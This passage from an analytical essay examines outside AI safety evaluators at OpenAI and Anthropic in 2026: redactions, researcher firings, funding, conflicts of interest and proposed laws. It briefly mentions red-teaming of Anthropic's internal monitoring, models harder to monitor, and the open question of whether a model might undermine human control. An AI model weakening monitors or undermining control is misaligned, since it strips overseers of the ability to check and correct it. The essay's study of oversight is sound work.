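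Such a rule is reasonable because employees misremember things, and some will speak more freely if they know a casual remark won't appear in a public report. But it gives OpenAI the most control where Apollo's only evidence is what an employee said. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined an attestation may not learn what the engineer said, or whether it was trivial or alarming.

Apollo Research considers the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", an essential part of the pilot. The contract extract from 2025 did nearly the opposite by making the agreement's own terms confidential. Apollo used the right in December, when its head of research complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment, and OpenAI had to answer in public. Faisal reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on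 safety. The complaint had not yet led to a wider scope, but outsiders knew about the problem months before either report was due. Otherwise, they could have read a narrow finding as a verdict on OpenAI's models in general.

OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, researchers who practise responsible disclosure give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. A delay makes sense when a report would help attackers, but less sense when the public needs the finding before a model's release.

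### Can readers allow for what is missing?

Critics of redaction rights argue that a company can influence what readers conclude without changing the evaluator's own words. They reason that readers judge a safety claim partly by the evidence printed with it, and that a company able to remove some of that evidence would rather look safe than unsafe. Their argument does not require proof that any company has rewritten an evaluator's conclusions.

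The first premise is plainly true of expert readers, and the agreements show that OpenAI can at least ask for evidence to be removed. The argument doesn't require bad faith, because staff deciding whether a document is confidential may look harder for reasons to withhold it if it is embarrassing.

Defenders can reply that if Apollo discloses that a claim rests on evidence it cannot show, careful readers will discount the claim, and a company that redacts too much will get little benefit from the report. That gives OpenAI a reason to limit its redactions, and it makes a disclosed redaction much better than a secret one.

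But readers cannot know how much to discount a conclusion when they can't see what was removed. A blacked-out paragraph might hide harmless code or a serious incident. Readers can judge better when the evaluator can describe the kind of evidence that is missing and say whether it supports or weakens the conclusion. An outsider who has seen the whole document can also vouch for the cuts, as METR was in a position to do in 2025 when it reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see Transluce's full findings, but the committee is part of OpenAI, so people who distrust the company may not be reassured.

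*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which the Washington think tank Brookings published shortly after the September pledges, is about how to ensure that the outside evaluators' results are useful. The paper is right to distinguish access from evidence. Six evaluators with four months inside a lab may learn a great deal, but the public can use only what they can establish and publish, so a company could greatly expand access while outsiders learn little more.

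### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an evaluator learns comes from employees, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI and some of its safety staff disagreed about what employees were allowed to share. On 1 October, Riley (2026) reported the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*.

*被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports OpenAI's reasons for firing three safety researchers. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found breaches of its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. It alleged that confidential information had been shared with an outside AI safety evaluator without following established procedures.

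If that is right, OpenAI had a legitimate concern, because an unauthorised disclosure would be harmful even if it were well intended. Evaluators ask companies to trust them with unreleased models and internal records, and a company will find that harder if its own staff ignore the rules for sharing them.

Korbak and fellow researchers replied in an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies. They said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had ever gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology publication, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI had responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

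Their accounts of the three cases differ a good deal. Korbak's case concerned his contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which the letter describes as unprecedented. According to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies as the work went on, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time. The letter also says METR could not have trusted the investigation without close communication.

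Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and believed that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

According to the letter, Wang's case involved an executive's email account and had nothing to do with an evaluator. She had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. So it would be misleading to describe all three dismissals simply as punishment for talking to METR.

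The two sides disagree mainly about the rules. The researchers do not deny sharing information with outsiders, and OpenAI alleges that some of the sharing did not follow its procedures. Both could be partly right if those procedures were unclear or changed during the investigation. The written policies and messages from that period would be much better evidence than either side's summary.

Karl Koch, who supports AI whistleblowers, argued on 12 October in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings exposed the dangers of self-policing. His argument has some force even if OpenAI is right about the facts, because the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches and chose the penalty.

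The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how its employees may work with outside safety groups. The November agreement with Apollo partly does this, through its list of approved contacts and its attestation rule. Employees who talk to Apollo now know better what OpenAI permits, but OpenAI has more say over whom Apollo hears from and what Apollo can repeat.

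## Independence: money, personal ties and the power to refuse

An evaluator can have the right to publish and still lack independence in other ways. Independence involves four separate conditions: the evaluator's income does not depend on the company or on what the evaluator finds, its staff have no personal or career stake in the result, it controls its own methods and conclusions, and the company cannot withdraw its standing at will.

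METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 met some of these conditions better than others. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its control over the text varied a lot. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off the final version. In October Anthropic held a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which disclosed the veto and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk.

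### Who pays the evaluators

METR depends on donations. Its listed supporters include The Audacious Project (a TED funding initiative), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It could therefore quarrel with a lab without running out of money.

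METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now also refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to such donations within limits, for example if the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. The stricter current rule makes sense because lab employees often own shares in their employer.

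METR accepts free tokens, the units of text by which labs measure and sell the use of their models. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so free tokens for a test create little dependence. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, for which it would otherwise have to buy them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used most of the tokens Anthropic gave it for that assessment to analyse data. METR could reduce concern about its dependence on labs by publishing what each lab's tokens are worth, or by buying the tokens it needs for other research.

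Apollo Research is more commercial, since it sells some of its work to labs and governments. It also promotes a product, Watcher, on its website. Selling Watcher could make Apollo less dependent on fees from labs if other businesses buy it, or more dependent if labs become the main customers. Despite these commercial interests, Apollo still said that the terms of its OpenAI pilot fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, which is some evidence that it will risk annoying a powerful partner.

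The groups in OpenAI's pilot have different financial ties to AI labs. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Goodfire, by contrast, received investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in April 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Declining a sale suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but it still has a financial interest in what both labs think of it, because one is an investor and the other a possible buyer.

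OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, published in November 2024. Outsiders learned around the turn of 2025 about the funding and that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. By then OpenAI had already publicised its o3 model's score on the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open. He said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

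Readers comparing models needed to know that OpenAI had funded the test and seen many of the answers, even though paying for a test is different from paying for a good score, and a company can have honest reasons to want a harder benchmark. Epoch had other sources of money, including $4.1 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in April 2024, but these didn't prevent a contract that kept OpenAI's funding secret.

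Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists the FrontierMath contract and two more from OpenAI in 2026, one of them to audit the benchmark's data. Epoch also commits there to disclosing any industry sponsorship and data access agreements. This is a good remedy for the secrecy, but Epoch still earns money from companies whose models it tests.

### Friends, spouses and future employers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) praised METR's candour but thought the disclosure understated the problem. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

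These ties became a political issue after the Hugging Face incident. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their links to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI risk research. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

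METR replied that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing is a good answer for that investigation, but it doesn't cover METR's later work inside OpenAI, where METR would need to keep that investigator off the project or disclose the marriage.

Critics often combine the two complaints, although they imply opposite biases. Someone who shares effective altruists' worries about AI might exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends at a lab might play it down. Readers concerned about exaggeration should check METR's alarming findings most closely, while those concerned about leniency should focus on its reassuring ones.

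AI companies and safety officials told Axios that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. That is true, and an evaluator who has never trained a large model may not know where to look. But evaluators and labs will keep hiring from each other, which is a reason for strict rules about who works on which assessment. Anthropic, for example, has advertised a job for which it suggested experience at METR, Apollo or the government institutes.

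The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that covers evaluators' independence and includes a checklist for them to fill in. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the standard. One checklist item covers whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the company they are evaluating or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company a month ago, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer "no". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

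This gap has already mattered. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR, is credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report. The report covered OpenAI, but its checklist does not mention his recent job there. Bak-Coleman also pointed out that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not disqualify Goodfire from its work for OpenAI.

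METR did disclose the job talks elsewhere in its report, which was more than the checklist required. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it still leaves the evaluator with a reason to please a future employer. Taking that person off the assessment would have solved that problem. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a sensible test from METR's conflict policy. Staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders probably would if they learned that an evaluator was negotiating a job with the company being assessed.

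Each Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval before the pilot, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. A lab has good reason to vet people who will see unreleased models, but it could also use vetting to keep out a known critic. Transluce could publish how many of its proposed staff OpenAI rejected, as it plans to do with refused requests for access.

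OpenAI's protocols for the pilot also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". In other industries, a cooling-off period is a wait before someone can move between an overseer and a company it oversees. Such a wait would address the problem of job talks better than AEF-1 does if it covered negotiations as well as employment.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges was responding to a September 2026 pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges argued that METR could not do that job because it was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

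Gyges considered the lack of independence the most serious problem, citing the social ties, the free tokens, which Gyges valued in the millions of dollars, and an indirect flow of money. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient financed a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR ten million dollars. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, advised ARC Evals in 2023. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Fortune (2025) reported.

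Gyges suspected that Coefficient had expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admitted having no proof. Even if so, $10 million is small compared with the $71 million METR raised in half of 2026, so Coefficient would have limited power over METR. METR has also published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. In March 2026, METR reported that an employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

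That record counts in METR's favour, though a friendly reviewer could report flaws that a company can fix. Telling the public that Anthropic had broken a major commitment would be a harder test for METR. The personal ties remain a weakness, and Gyges suggested that METR address them by hiring an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

Gyges compared METR's roughly 35 employees with the thousands at Anthropic and guessed that only a tiny fraction of METR's staff worked directly on evaluations. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, although some do other research. An evaluator also doesn't need to watch everyone at a lab. For the November assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

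A small team can answer a well-defined question, but two or three people cannot do the job Amodei described, which was to verify all of a company's safety commitments and catch its incidents as they happen. Gyges was right about the staffing for a bank-style supervisor, at least in September. METR's new money will help it hire. Anthropic has since brought in SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and started giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

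The argument about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's staff know this, and they may soften a report to keep that access even if nobody asks them to. Bak-Coleman makes the same point about AEF-1, under which an evaluator can disclose every payment and still worry that the company won't invite it back.

METR has some leverage because, if Anthropic expelled it, METR could tell the public and Anthropic would have to explain why it had broken a prominent promise. That leverage is strongest when people are paying attention. Anthropic could let an agreement expire quietly or offer slightly less access each time, and neither would attract as much notice as an expulsion.

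Another reply is that it is too early to give anyone a supervisor's powers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. She argued that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the legal minimum against which a bank supervisor can check a bank's capital.

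Cotra's argument is a good reason to be modest about what evaluators can certify, but it is less convincing as a defence of revocable access, because researchers need steady access to develop better methods. The argument also undermines Amodei's comparison with banking. METR had made no such claim for itself, and said in 2024 that it had not audited any model. Gyges's case is much stronger against the comparison than against METR's published work.

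### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Two days after Gyges's essay appeared, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Those three organizations stood to gain work and better terms if labs accepted the letter. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI meet the letter's five conditions to different degrees.

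| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and disclosed conflicts | Mostly: METR is unpaid, but has free tokens and social ties | Mostly: Transluce is unpaid and has editorial control, subject to redactions |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Yes: SecureBio and Accenture also take part | Partly: OpenAI chose four groups, but the first work is all on alignment and safeguards |
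| Openness about methods, access and findings, with narrow, time-limited redactions | Partly: METR can describe redactions, but they covered most of the key evidence | Partly: Transluce can describe its terms, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Partly: donors fund METR, but Anthropic can end its access | Partly: OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but decides whether it gets more access |
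| Access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work | Anthropic calls it "employee-like" | No, by Transluce's own account |

Apollo has strong rights to describe its terms, but OpenAI limits which employees Apollo's team may talk to. Goodfire least fits the letter's idea of an evaluator because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Protection from retaliation is the condition voluntary agreements are least likely to meet. The letter calls for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Donors can provide that funding. A company can sign a contract promising not to sue and still decline to renew it.

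### Putting access into law

Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' transparency efforts were good but depended only on their goodwill, which he thought was not enough. A company could limit its discretion by contract. Gyges suggested that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such a contract could run for several years and let the evaluator go to court if the company cut off its access, though rival labs could still offer less.

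In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require all frontier labs to accept outside testing, have evaluators inside the company and carry out risk assessments. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Congress passed such a law, a lab could no longer remove all its evaluators because it disliked a report.

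Independence would still depend heavily on who chose the evaluators. Labs might replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. If the government chose, the decision could become political, and some White House officials already distrust the groups with the most experience. A public body could assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them through a levy on the labs, so that an evaluator's income wouldn't depend on a lab's opinion of its work.

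Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. The worry is that established companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than newcomers, and that Anthropic would be writing its existing practices into law for its rivals to follow.

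The cost of hosting evaluators is a weak basis for this objection. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to host a few outsiders, and a law could exempt smaller developers. A shortage of evaluators would be a bigger problem for newcomers. If only a few groups were qualified and they were already busy at Anthropic and OpenAI, a new lab might have to wait months for an evaluator before it could legally proceed.

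Sacks's objection applies more strongly to the other parts of the plan, because a compulsory wait or a government veto over training could protect whichever company was ahead when the rule took effect. Congress could guarantee evaluators' access without adopting either. Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to match its terms, but it would also lose the power to shut evaluators out.
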